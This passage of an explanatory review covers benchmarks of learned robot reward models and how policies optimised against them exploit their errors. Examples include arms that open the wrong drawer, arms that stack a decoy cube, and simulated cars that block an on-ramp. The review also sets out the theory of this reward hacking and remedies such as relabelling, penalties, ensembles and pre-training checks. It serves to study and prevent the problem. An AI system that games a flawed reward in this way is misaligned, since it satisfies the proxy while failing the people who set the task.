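On pick-and-place tasks, the models agreed with people on 72% to 77% of pairs. Agreement fell to the low or mid 60s for turning objects round and for pouring, and to between 52% and 62% for using tools. If each of the 47 tool-use tasks supplied a single pair, the standard error would be about seven percentage points, so it is unclear whether even the best model did better than guessing on those tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop from pick-and-place to tool use.

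Adding up rewards is a stricter test than comparing final scores, because an attempt that makes quick early progress and then fails can collect a higher total than one that starts slowly and succeeds. But the videos also show errors that aren't due to the choice of measure. In one, from Tian and colleagues' own laboratory, a two-armed robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but the reward from all three models kept rising. In another, a robot poured nuts from a cup and some landed outside the plate, but the rewards from GVL and ReWiND kept rising.

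The instruction for the lid explicitly ruled out the collision, and people watching the video could see it happen. The models had learned signs of progress that usually accompany success, such as a lid approaching the table, and gave too little weight to mistakes along the way.

### The case for collecting failures

Tian and colleagues attribute these errors mainly to a shortage of recorded failures. A language model can easily generate thousands of bad answers that people can read immediately, but a robot has to act out each failure in real time and may damage itself or its surroundings. Labs also discard many of the failures they do record, because imitation learning needs good demonstrations.

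Artificial failures are an imperfect substitute for real ones. Reversing a video teaches a model to score backward playback lower, but Liang, Lin and colleagues point out that in a real failure, such as a dropped object, events still run forward in time.

To test whether real failures help, Tian and colleagues added examples to GVL's prompt without retraining the model. They tried three versions:

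- **Descriptions.** A language model summarised RoboArena evaluators' comments on what had gone wrong in each task. This brought no significant improvement.
- **Descriptions with video.** Each description came with frames from a real failure. Accuracy rose by about 8% on simple tasks such as pick-and-place, where failures are usually easy to see.
- **Descriptions, video and step-by-step rewards.** Accuracy rose by about 10% even on pouring and tool use, the hardest tasks.

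In the third version, the rewards came from GVL rather than from hand labelling. Tian and colleagues ran GVL ten times on a pair of attempts, kept a set of rewards that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had, and used the worse attempt's rewards as the example.

The examples came from the same tasks as the test, so the experiment shows that a model can use a failure closely related to the one it is judging. It doesn't show that training on many failures would teach a model to recognise new ones. The Robometer experiments are better evidence for that, because training on real failures helped the model rank attempts more accurately when they involved robots and scenes it had not seen.

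In *FailBench*, Navasardyan and colleagues tested five models that other researchers had fine-tuned to judge robot success or detect failures, and all five scored below the general-purpose models they were built from. The larger version of RoboReward had a balanced accuracy of 0.62, against 0.68 for its base model. Balanced accuracy averages the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5. Two of the five were less than half a percentage point behind. One of these, Guardian, scored higher than its base model on the two collections made by its own developers but four points lower on the other eleven.

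Failure data from a narrow source can therefore teach a model to recognise that source's failures, and a test from the same source may hide the problem. RoboFAC-7B had a published accuracy of 80.6%, but about 80% of its test videos were failures. On a balanced set from the same collection, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures. This supports Tian and colleagues' proposal that many laboratories and companies should release the failures that already occur in routine work. They don't think anyone needs to cause dangerous failures on purpose, and they see simulated failures as an addition to real ones.

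*FailBench* also considers the objection that the models lack information, such as force and touch, and replies that people judged the same behaviour accurately without it. This reply works well for a lid hitting a bowl, but less well for fitting parts together, where success can depend on whether two surfaces touch. No model tested exceeded a balanced accuracy of 0.60 on assembly tasks. Some of the original recordings include force or sound, but the models didn't receive this data, so nobody yet knows how much it would help.

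Another objection is that a model's low confidence could flag unfamiliar cases. Tian and colleagues answer that developers who have only examples of success can't set a reliable confidence threshold, because they can't measure how often the model scores a failure as a success.

### Progress or elapsed time?

Ordinary recordings contain few of the cases that best separate real success from its appearance. Liang, Lin and colleagues therefore built RRM-Bench-1K, which they published with their November 2026 survey. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks under learned policies. Annotators marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part of a task, and a program turned these marks into a score that falls when the robot loses something it had achieved. Four suites of videos test different contrasts:

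| Contrast | Example | What a good reward model would do |
|---|---|---|
| Motion and effect | The robot wipes a table but leaves the stain | Score it below an attempt that removes the stain |
| Right and wrong result | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket | Score it below an attempt that uses the right basket |
| Kept and lost progress | The robot shelves books, then knocks over the shelf | Lower the score when the shelf falls |
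| Clear and blocked view | The camera misses an object going into a drawer | Report that it can't tell |

Researchers commonly evaluate progress models by value-order correlation, which measures how closely a model's score rises with time in successful videos. A model that ignores the video and reports only the fraction of time elapsed gets a perfect correlation of 1, because the test then compares time with itself.

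An accurate model can score lower than this clock. Suppose a robot drops an object, picks it up again and then finishes the task, so that its true progress at five evenly spaced moments is 0, 0.5, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. A model that outputs exactly these values gets a correlation of 0.90.

Liang, Lin and colleagues included the clock as a control, and it had a higher correlation than every model they tested. They also ran a test that the clock fails. They took 17,381 one-second steps in which the true state of the task changed, and checked whether each model's score moved in the right direction. Only about one change in ten was a fall, so a predictor that always answers "rising" is right 90% of the time. The researchers therefore calculated F1 separately for rises and falls and averaged the two. Always answering "rising" gets 0.95 for rises and 0 for falls, an average of 0.47. This was still better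 than half of the 18 specialised evaluators that worked from a single camera.

### Final verdicts and step-by-step rewards

The full study covered 27 evaluators, seven of them general-purpose vision-language models. The table shows some of the best-known or strongest. VLAC-Cut and Flora-Rewarder are specialised models trained to judge robots, and the RoboReward result is for the smaller version of that model. The general-purpose models in the last three rows received each video as a sequence of images. "Order of final scores" measures how well a model ranks attempts by how much of the task they completed, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

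| Evaluator | Value-order correlation | Order of final scores | Real falls detected | Reported falls that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.00 | 0 | 0% | – |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4% | 21% |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26% | 18% |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27% | 28% |
| Flora-Rewarder | 0.92 | 0.57 | 47% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.89 | 0.60 | 20% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24% | 70% |
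| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24% | 74% |

The general-purpose models gave the best final verdicts. In 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. But it detected only a quarter of the falls. When it was shown only two successive images at a time, it detected 36%, but two-thirds of the falls it reported were false alarms.

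A final verdict is easier to get right than a reward at every step because it depends mostly on how the scene looks at the end. If a robot drops a cup, picks it up and puts it in the right place, a model can miss the drop and still give the correct final score. A reward at every step has to fall at the drop and rise again at the recovery. RoboReward has only five grades, which is too coarse for most of these changes, so its score stayed the same in 73% of them. Yet when Liang, Lin and colleagues kept the 10% of attempts that it scored highest, 93% of those were complete.

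Training labels also contribute to the problem, because many progress models learn from successful demonstrations labelled by elapsed time, which contain no examples of a robot losing progress. In attempts that had setbacks or ended unfinished, the scores of 17 of the 27 evaluators usually followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

The general-purpose models detected some setbacks much better than others. After a drop or a failed release, they reported lost progress much more often than their overall rate of reporting it would predict. After the robot put something in the wrong place, they did hardly better than that rate. A wrong placement looks like progress unless the model checks it against the instruction. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose to full completion in the video of the wrong basket, and it didn't fall in another video where a robot made a watering motion without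 watering the plant.

Final scores can also credit failed attempts. Liang, Lin and colleagues took 34 failed attempts from the first two suites and counted how many received a final score at least as high as the median for completed attempts at the same task. The share was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer and 12% for Claude Opus 5.5, but 50% for VLAC-Cut and 72% for VLAC-8B, a related specialised model. The best three models differ by only one or two attempts. VLAC-Cut's result is more informative, because that model had the best F1 for falls among the specialised models that used one camera.

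*FLORA* (2026), which introduced Flora-Rewarder, also found that a model can follow a task well without noticing failures. People labelled the quality of two-armed robots' actions at 4,861 steps in 40 recordings. GPT-6 Astra detected none of the failures, even though it had followed tasks closely in another test, with a value-order correlation of 0.989. Flora-Rewarder detected more failures, but it also labelled about 11% of normal steps as failures. If one step in fifty were a failure and Flora-Rewarder detected every one, more than four-fifths of the steps it labelled as failures would still be normal.

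### When the camera misses the decisive moment

None of the 27 evaluators had the option to answer that it lacked the evidence to judge. The specialised models return a score for every query, and the researchers prompted the general-purpose models to give a number or choose between forward and backward. The study therefore doesn't show whether the general-purpose models would have given that answer if the prompts had allowed it.

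Their answers on 22 videos with no visible evidence about the task suggest that they might sometimes have done so. When they had to choose between forward and backward for each pair of images, six of the seven reported progress 55% to 99% of the time. When they scored a whole video, their scores stayed almost constant. That is sensible when nothing relevant is visible, but a constant score could also mean that the robot is stuck.

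The same ambiguity affects final scores. In one successful attempt, a robot opened a drawer, put a bottle opener inside and closed it. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a final score of 1.00 from the front camera but 0.04 from the wrist camera, which faced the front of the drawer and didn't show the placement. From the 0.04 alone, a person couldn't tell whether the robot had failed or the camera hadn't shown the result.

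Navasardyan and colleagues found the opposite error in somewhat older general-purpose models, which tended to judge an attempt successful when the outcome was unclear. In one case, Gemma's written explanation left open whether a toy was in a drawer or only at the drawer's opening, but Gemma still judged the attempt a success. More reasoning didn't seem to help, since Gemma's explanations were longer on average when it was wrong.

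Better visual evidence helps more. With three synchronised cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's average F1 for judging rises and falls from pairs of images increased from 0.64 to 0.73. In *FailBench*, cropping the video to the area that decided the outcome raised the best model's balanced accuracy by about two points.

### Are good rankings enough for filtering?

The filtering results from RRM-Bench-1K support the view of Liang, Lin and colleagues that the best models already rank whole attempts well enough to choose training data. All the attempts in Robometer's top-ranked tenth were complete, compared with 47% of attempts overall. That tenth contains at most about 30 attempts, so the true rate could be somewhat lower, but it is clearly far higher than random selection would give.

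This level of purity requires throwing away a lot of good data. If 47% of attempts are complete and the team keeps only a tenth of all attempts, it discards almost four-fifths of the complete ones. That may be acceptable for a large archive, but not for a small set of recordings that took weeks to collect.

A less strict filter lets more failures into the training data. Suppose a model correctly identifies 77% of successes and 77% of failures, which matches the best balanced accuracy in *FailBench*, and a team keeps every attempt it labels a success. If 47% of 1,000 attempts succeeded, the filter keeps 362 successes and 122 failures, so a quarter of the new training data shows failures. If only 10% succeeded, it keeps 77 successes and 207 failures, so the filter is least reliable for a policy that rarely succeeds.

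A model that repeatedly accepts the wrong basket when filtering recordings will fill the training data with that mistake. *No Free Checker* argues that filtering can tolerate errors because they average out over many recordings, but this holds only for random errors. RRM-Bench-1K also counts an attempt as complete if it meets the task's stated conditions, so its filtering results don't show whether the robots in the selected recordings worked carefully. A team can reduce both risks by having people check a sample of the selected recordings before training a policy on them.

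## What happens when a policy is optimised against a learned reward?

These errors appeared in recordings from robots that had not trained on the reward model's scores. Training a policy on those scores can produce a bad policy even if the reward model is accurate on the behaviour people judged.

### How a rare error becomes common

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write a policy's return as an average of the rewards in the states it visits. Let d₀(s) be the share of time that the old policy, whose behaviour people labelled, spends in state s, and let d(s) be the new policy's share, with later steps counting for less in both. If R is the reward people want and R̂ is the learned one, then

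learned return − true return = Σ d(s)[R̂(s) − R(s)] / (1 − γ)

where γ is the discount factor. Each d(s) equals d₀(s) multiplied by the ratio d(s)/d₀(s). Replacing every ratio with the largest one, C, and every error with its absolute size can only increase the right-hand side, so

gap ≤ Cε / (1 − γ)

where ε is the average size of the error on the old policy's states. A validation set estimates ε. It can't estimate C, which depends on a policy that doesn't exist yet.

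Suppose a driving reward model outputs +1 or −1 and is right 97% of the time on the old policy's driving. In the other 3%, the car is on a stretch of verge that deserves −1 but gets +1. Each of these errors has size 2, so the average error ε is 0.06. Reinforcement learning then finds a policy that spends 60% of its time on that verge and 40% in the correct lane. The model gives +1 at every step, so the average learned reward is 1.0, while the average true reward is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

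If the new policy visits every part of the verge 20 times as often as the old one did, C is 20 and Cε is 1.2, which is exactly the gap per step. With a discount factor of 0.9, the gap in return is 12. The model's accuracy is 97% on the old policy's driving but 40% on the new policy's.

If no state had become more than twice as common, the new policy could have spent at most 6% of its time on the verge, and the gap per step could have been at most 0.12. If the new policy reaches a state that the old one never visited, C is infinite and the bound puts no limit on the gap.

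### How low would the error have to be?

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, ask when a low average error in the learned reward guarantees a good policy. They measure a policy by its regret, which is 0 for the best possible policy and 1 for the worst.

Their positive result requires labelled data in which every combination of state and action has some chance of appearing. There is then always an average error low enough to keep regret below any chosen limit L. It is sufficient that

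ε < [(1 − γ)/√2] × (range of returns / range of rewards) × (lowest probability in the data) × L

where ε is now a fraction of the reward range. Suppose there are a million equally common combinations, L is 0.1, and returns vary as widely as they can. The average error must then be below 0.00000007. Completely misjudging one combination in the million would already exceed that limit 14 times over. Fluri and colleagues also prove that nobody can loosen this condition by more than a factor of √2.

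The negative result assumes a fixed average error, ε. Suppose the states and actions that a bad policy visits make up less than ε of the data. A reward model could give all of them the maximum reward and be right about everything else. Its average error would stay below ε, but the bad policy would score best under that model. If at least 1/ε bad policies have no states or actions in common, any dataset must cover at least one of them poorly, so no dataset is safe. With an error of 3%, 34 such policies are enough.

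One precaution is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point, such as an imitation policy. Fluri and colleagues find that this can help but doesn't remove the problem. If the reward model's error is low enough and the starting policy leaves room for improvement under the penalty, the trained policy is guaranteed to be better than the starting one. But for any fixed error and penalty, some datasets allow a very bad result. The reward model can mistakenly give some behaviour a reward large enough to outweigh the penalty, and this hardly affects the average error if the data contain few examples of that behaviour.

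These are worst-case results. In a summary of the paper, Lukas Fluri points out that they concern whether some harmful reward model fits the data, not how likely training is to produce it, and that deep learning often does better than its worst case. The results rule out a guarantee based on average error alone, but measuring how often the problem occurs requires experiments.

### Rewards that failed a new learner

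In an early set of experiments on reusing learned rewards, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model with the method of Christiano and colleagues, which alternates policy training with new comparisons, but used a program instead of a person to make the comparisons. They then froze the reward model and used it to train a new policy from random starting parameters.

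In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original policy trained while keeping the number of comparisons the same. The original policy ran better after eight million training steps than after one million, but fresh policies trained on the resulting reward did worse. They suggest that a policy that soon runs well produces mostly good clips, so the reward model is trained on few examples of the transition from bad running to good, where a fresh policy needs guidance.

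A reward model can therefore work for the policy trained alongside it even if the model has not learned what the task requires. The original policy had stopped making its early mistakes, so the model no longer needed to score them correctly. These experiments were small and had simple true rewards, but they are a reason to test a reward model again before using it for a different robot or learning algorithm.

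### The wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, a robot arm learned to open both the right drawer and the wrong one more often. Luo and colleagues compared several rewards under the same conditions. The arm had to open the middle drawer of a simulated cabinet by at least 54 millimetres. The upper drawer was already partly open. A wrong-object failure meant that the arm failed at the task and pulled the upper drawer out by more than another 20 millimetres.

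Each training run started from the same policy, which had learned from demonstrations, and included 5,040 practice attempts. Luo and colleagues then tested the resulting policy on 512 fixed starting conditions. In the control runs, the reward was how far the middle drawer had opened, which they read from the simulator. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
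|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 17.2% | 14.1% |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| RoboReward | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| True completion | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Wrong-object failures rose by at least nine points in every Robometer run. After three more runs with each reward, these failures were 8.3 points higher with Robometer than with true completion, with a margin of error of 3.3. The starting policy, algorithm and amount of practice were the same, so the reward caused the difference. The effect was smaller with another starting policy and cabinet layout, where Robometer raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8.

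A test of Robometer's accuracy before training would not have raised much concern. On the starting policy's attempts, a success scored higher than a failure 85% of the time. But successes outscored wrong-object failures only 54% of the time, hardly better than guessing. The overall figure was still high because wrong-object failures made up just 17% of all failures, and successes outscored the rest 91% of the time.

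Luo and colleagues also rescored the recordings with different instructions. When the instruction was to pick up a cup, all the scores fell almost to zero. When it was to open the top drawer, attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher than the others, at 0.75 against 0.60. Robometer distinguished opening a drawer from picking up a cup, but not opening the middle drawer from opening the top one.

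### Why wrong-object failures grew

To explain the result, Luo and colleagues use a simplified model of training. The policy maximises its average score minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour has moved from the starting policy's:

Σ π(τ)r(τ) − β Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

Here τ is a rollout, r(τ) is its score, and π₀(τ) and π(τ) are its probabilities under the starting policy and the new one. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one rollout to another gains nothing. The value of extra probability,

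r(τ) − β log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)] − β

must therefore be the same for every rollout. Solving for π(τ) gives

π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ)e^(kr(τ))

with k = 1/β. Training multiplies each rollout's probability by a weight that grows with its score, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. A larger k means stronger optimisation.

When k is small, e^(kr) is about 1 + kr. If an outcome has a starting share p and a mean reward r₁, and the mean reward of all rollouts is r₀, its new share is about

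p(1 + kr₁) / (1 + kr₀) ≈ p[1 + k(r₁ − r₀)]

so the outcome becomes more common if its mean reward is above the overall mean. A wrong-object failure doesn't have to score higher than a success to become more common. It only has to score higher than the average of the attempts it competes with, and most of the starting policy's attempts were failures that made little progress.

The drawer results illustrate this, even with just one average reward for each kind of outcome. Robometer's mean score was 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which implies about 0.18 for the other failures. With k = 2, the calculation is:

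| Outcome | Starting share | Mean reward r | Weight e^(2r) | Share × weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 0.62 | 30% |
| Wrong-object failure | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 0.48 | 23% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 0.98 | 47% |

The actual shares after the five Robometer runs were 27%, 25% and 48%. The value k = 2 gives changes of about the right size, so the close match isn't independent evidence for the rule, but the directions of the changes don't depend on that choice. Luo and colleagues calculated this more carefully, using each attempt's own score and setting k from the measured rise in reward. They predicted that wrong-object failures would rise by 7.2 points, and the average rise over eight runs was 10.2. The formula can only reweight behaviour that the starting policy already produced, whereas real training also creates new behaviour.

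The result of strong optimisation depends less on average scores than on which outcomes score highest. In another experiment, Luo and colleagues trained a selector to choose among 24 fixed noise patterns for a diffusion policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts and successes fell from 12 to 4, while Robometer's average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79. Anyone measuring success would notice this, but the milder exploitation in the main drawer experiment is easier to miss because success rises too.

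### Two cubes and three arrangements

The stacking task tested the rule on a different kind of competition. The arm had to put the target, a bright red cube, on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The starting policy had learned from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the decoy, and it chose a cube mainly by position. Stacking the decoy more often therefore meant stacking the target less often, so the relevant comparison was between the score for stacking the decoy and the score for stacking the target.

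Robometer gave higher scores to cubes stacked from the second of the two positions. When a nearly red decoy was in that position, stacking the decoy scored 0.67 on average and stacking the target scored 0.55. The rule therefore predicted more decoy stacks there, but not when the cubes swapped places. In a third arrangement, the target stayed in the first position and the decoy was sometimes blue. Robometer gave low scores for stacking the blue cube. The policy tended to pick the same position whatever the decoy's colour, so the rule predicted that these low scores would shift it towards the target.

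| Arrangement | Prediction before training | Decoy stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Target first, nearly red decoy | Increase | 20% → 69% |
| Target second, nearly red decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |
| Target first, nearly red or blue decoy | No increase | 18% → 0% |

Training on true success eliminated decoy stacks in all three arrangements. Training on Robometer made the fault much worse in one arrangement and removed it in the others. We therefore can't predict from a reward model's error rate alone whether a policy will learn to exploit its errors, because that also depends on what else the policy might do.

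### From simulation to a physical robot

Luo and colleagues then ran the drawer policies on a real robot arm without further training, using a cabinet with the same dimensions as the simulated one. Each row of the table covers 120 trials, and the trained policies come from three training runs per reward.

| Policy | Success | Wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
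| Trained on Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Trained on true completion | 20.0% | 10.0% |

Training on Robometer's reward raised the rate of wrong-object failures by 14.2 percentage points compared with training on true task completion (95% interval about 4 to 25 points). The success rate also rose after Robometer training, but that could be due to chance. All these policies failed in at least four-fifths of the trials, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a competent robot would behave. It does show that a fault learned in simulation can carry over to hardware. None of the policies was trained on the physical robot, where practice is slower and people may notice a fault before training ends.

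### Labelling the new policy's behaviour

In the driving example, an instructor could label some of the new policy's driving and refit the reward model. With equal amounts of old and new driving, the misjudged verge makes up 31.5% of the combined data. A model that kept its mistake would be right on only 68.5% of that data, so training strongly favours correcting it. No state can be more than twice as common in the new driving as in the combined data, so C is at most 2. That limit holds only until the policy changes again, so teams repeat the process.

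The robot teams led by Singh and Cabi both needed human feedback on behaviour that their reward models wrongly scored highly. The most systematic comparison of ways to repeat this correction comes from research on language models. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of labelling, refitting and policy training, with a much larger reward model in place of human raters. The learned reward came closer to the larger model's judgements with each round, but the gains shrank after three rounds, and the policy still exploited some errors in the learned reward after four.

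Refitting the reward on all the labels collected worked better than using only the newest ones or a fixed-size sample. It was also safer to restart each round from the original policy, because a policy that had exploited an earlier reward was hard to correct, even with a better reward. Restarting discards what the policy learned in earlier rounds, which is a bigger drawback for a robot that practises in real time. Wolf and colleagues' language models also gave one response to each instruction, whereas a robot's early actions affect every later state.

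In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues fitted a small classifier to 384 attempts at the drawer task, which the simulator had labelled as successes or failures. Three-quarters of the attempts came from policies developed earlier in the project, including some trained on learned rewards. Training the second policy further with this classifier as the reward raised success by 15.8 points without increasing wrong-object failures. Multiplying the classifier's output by Robometer's score gave no further improvement. On a physical robot, a person would have to provide the 384 labels, and another task would need its own classifier.

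### Staying close to the imitation policy

The error bound is a reason to limit how far the new policy moves from the old one. The limit needs to apply to the states the policy visits, because these can change a lot even if its choices in each state hardly change. Suppose a car leaves its lane with a probability of 0.3% per step and returns with a probability of 9.7%. In the long run, it spends 0.3/(0.3 + 9.7) = 3% of its time outside the lane. If training changes those probabilities to 3% and 2%, each by less than eight percentage points, the car spends 60% of its time outside.

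Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise changes in the states and actions that a policy visits. They compared this with the more common penalty on changes in the policy's choice of action in each state. In one simulation, a few automated cars help to control motorway traffic. The flawed reward is average speed, and the true goal is to reduce everyone's travel time. Without a penalty, the automated cars learned to block an on-ramp, which sped up the motorway while cars on the ramp waited indefinitely. In another simulation, a policy gives insulin, and the flawed reward puts too much weight on the insulin's cost. The table shows the true reward in thousands, where higher (closer to zero) is better.

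| Training | Traffic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | −2.28 | −72.6 |
| Flawed reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on changed action choices | −1.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on changed states and actions visited | −1.15 | −47.6 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −43.4 |

Both penalties worked in traffic, but only the penalty on visited states and actions improved the insulin policy. That penalty requires training another network to distinguish the two policies' behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each method's results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward. A developer couldn't choose that strength without a way to measure the true reward.

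A penalty on distance from the starting policy applies equally to good and bad changes. In *CriticHack*, policies trained on Robometer ended up about as far from the starting policy as those trained on true completion. Stopping early didn't solve the problem either, because it reduced the benefit as well as the harm. From the second starting policy, a quarter of the training raised success by 1.1 points and wrong-object failures by 0.7, while the full training raised them by 8.4 and 3.8.

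The imitation policy can also be a poor reference in unfamiliar situations. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues point out in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that an imitator with little relevant data can't rule out actions that its demonstrator would never take. Suppose a human driver would never turn towards a barrier at an unusual junction, but the imitator gives that action a probability of 1%. A new policy that always turns towards the barrier incurs a KL penalty of log(1/0.01) = 4.6 for that decision. The penalty would be infinite if it were measured against the human driver instead of the imitator.

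Cohen and colleagues prove that, for an idealised imitator, the necessary penalty grows extremely slowly as demonstrations are added, because simple new situations keep arising. Their experiments used a language model, so they don't show how large the effect is for robots. Cohen and colleagues propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, but the version with formal guarantees is not yet practical to compute.

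### Combining several reward models

Another remedy is to train several reward models and average their scores. If their errors on unfamiliar states are independent and similar in size, averaging five models reduces the typical error to 1/√5, or about 45%, of a single model's. Using the lowest score instead is more cautious, because one low score is enough to keep the reward low. Each model has to score the policy's behaviour, so adding models requires more computation.

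McKinney and colleagues tested averaging reward models in a small simulated world with two rooms, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agents seldom visited the outer room, and single reward models sometimes scored it too high. Some new agents trained on a single model did much worse than the original agents, but none trained on the average of five models did. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, averaging the models from successive rounds did not clearly beat using the latest one alone when the models were small, but combining larger models helped more.

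Averaging reward models doesn't remove an error they share. Averaging Robometer and RoboReward in the drawer task would give wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.78, compared with 0.56 for all attempts. The rule therefore predicts that these failures would still become more common, although nobody has trained a policy on that average.

### Checking the reward before training

A team can use the rule to test a reward before training on it. The team runs the starting policy, labels each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another kind of failure, and scores all the attempts with the reward model. If wrong-object failures score higher on average than the other attempts, training is likely to make them more common.

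This took between 120 and 512 attempts in *CriticHack*, compared with 5,040 for one training run. On a physical robot, a person can label the attempts from video. The prediction was right in all nine cases that Luo and colleagues tested, seven of which they predicted before training. Robometer's scores on videos of the physical robot's starting policy also gave the correct warning, averaging 0.59 for wrong-object failures and 0.10 overall.

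However, all nine cases came from the same two tasks. The team has to know which failure to look for, and the starting policy has to produce enough examples of it, so the check can't detect a trick that the robot discovers only during training. The check also requires a judgement about which outcomes compete, and the correct prediction in the stacking task depended on that judgement.

### Putting the other objects back

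Luo and colleagues also designed a fix that needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, a program puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back where it started, renders the images again and gives them to Robometer. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer in its original position, so the robot gets no credit for moving it. The mean score of wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall mean of 0.27, while successes still scored 0.61.

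Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on true completion. In the stacking arrangement where training on Robometer had made performance worse, decoy stacks disappeared and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical robot, the repaired policies had wrong-object failures in 10.8% of trials, less than half the rate of the policies trained on the original Robometer scores. Re-rendering the images without moving the objects back didn't help, which confirms that moving them back solved the problem.

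A simpler rule, which gave no reward if any unmentioned object moved by more than a millimetre, reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. Nearly all of the starting policy's successes nudged another drawer, so the rule withheld their reward too.

The repair requires a simulator that can reset individual objects and a correct list of the objects that shouldn't count. It can't be used in the same way for training on a physical robot, because nobody can rerun the video with the upper drawer back in its original position. It also can't correct mistakes in how the robot handles the right object. If the robot slams the middle drawer, the new images show that drawer just as the original images did.

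### Measuring outcomes without the reward

None of these remedies guarantees a good policy, so a team also needs a measure of success that doesn't come from the training reward. The steering agent had no such measure of its lane choice. A simulator can often report the positions of objects with little extra work, but with a physical robot, people may have to watch the attempts. They should record what kind of failure occurred, because the success rate alone would have made Robometer's effect on the drawer task look entirely beneficial.

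It takes less work to score the policy with other reward models that it didn't train on. *No Free Checker* proposes dividing the rise in these models' average score by the rise in the training reward. A ratio of 1 means that the average score rose as much as the training reward, and 0 means that it didn't rise at all. If the training reward rises by 0.4 and the average score rises by 0.1, the ratio is 0.25, so only a quarter of the gain appears in the other models' scores.

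This works only if the other models make different mistakes. In the drawer task, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-object failures the same mean score of 0.95, compared with 0.79 across all attempts. If its average score for each kind of outcome stayed the same, it would rate the Robometer-trained policies at about 0.84. Roughly half of that apparent improvement from 0.79 would come from opening the wrong drawer.

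People who review the attempts need a large enough sample to distinguish a real increase in failures from chance. With 50 attempts before training and 50 after, they would expect wrong-object failures to rise from about seven to 12 or 13, which could easily be chance. With 512 attempts each time, the same increase in the failure rate would take the count from 72 to about 128, which is very unlikely to be chance.
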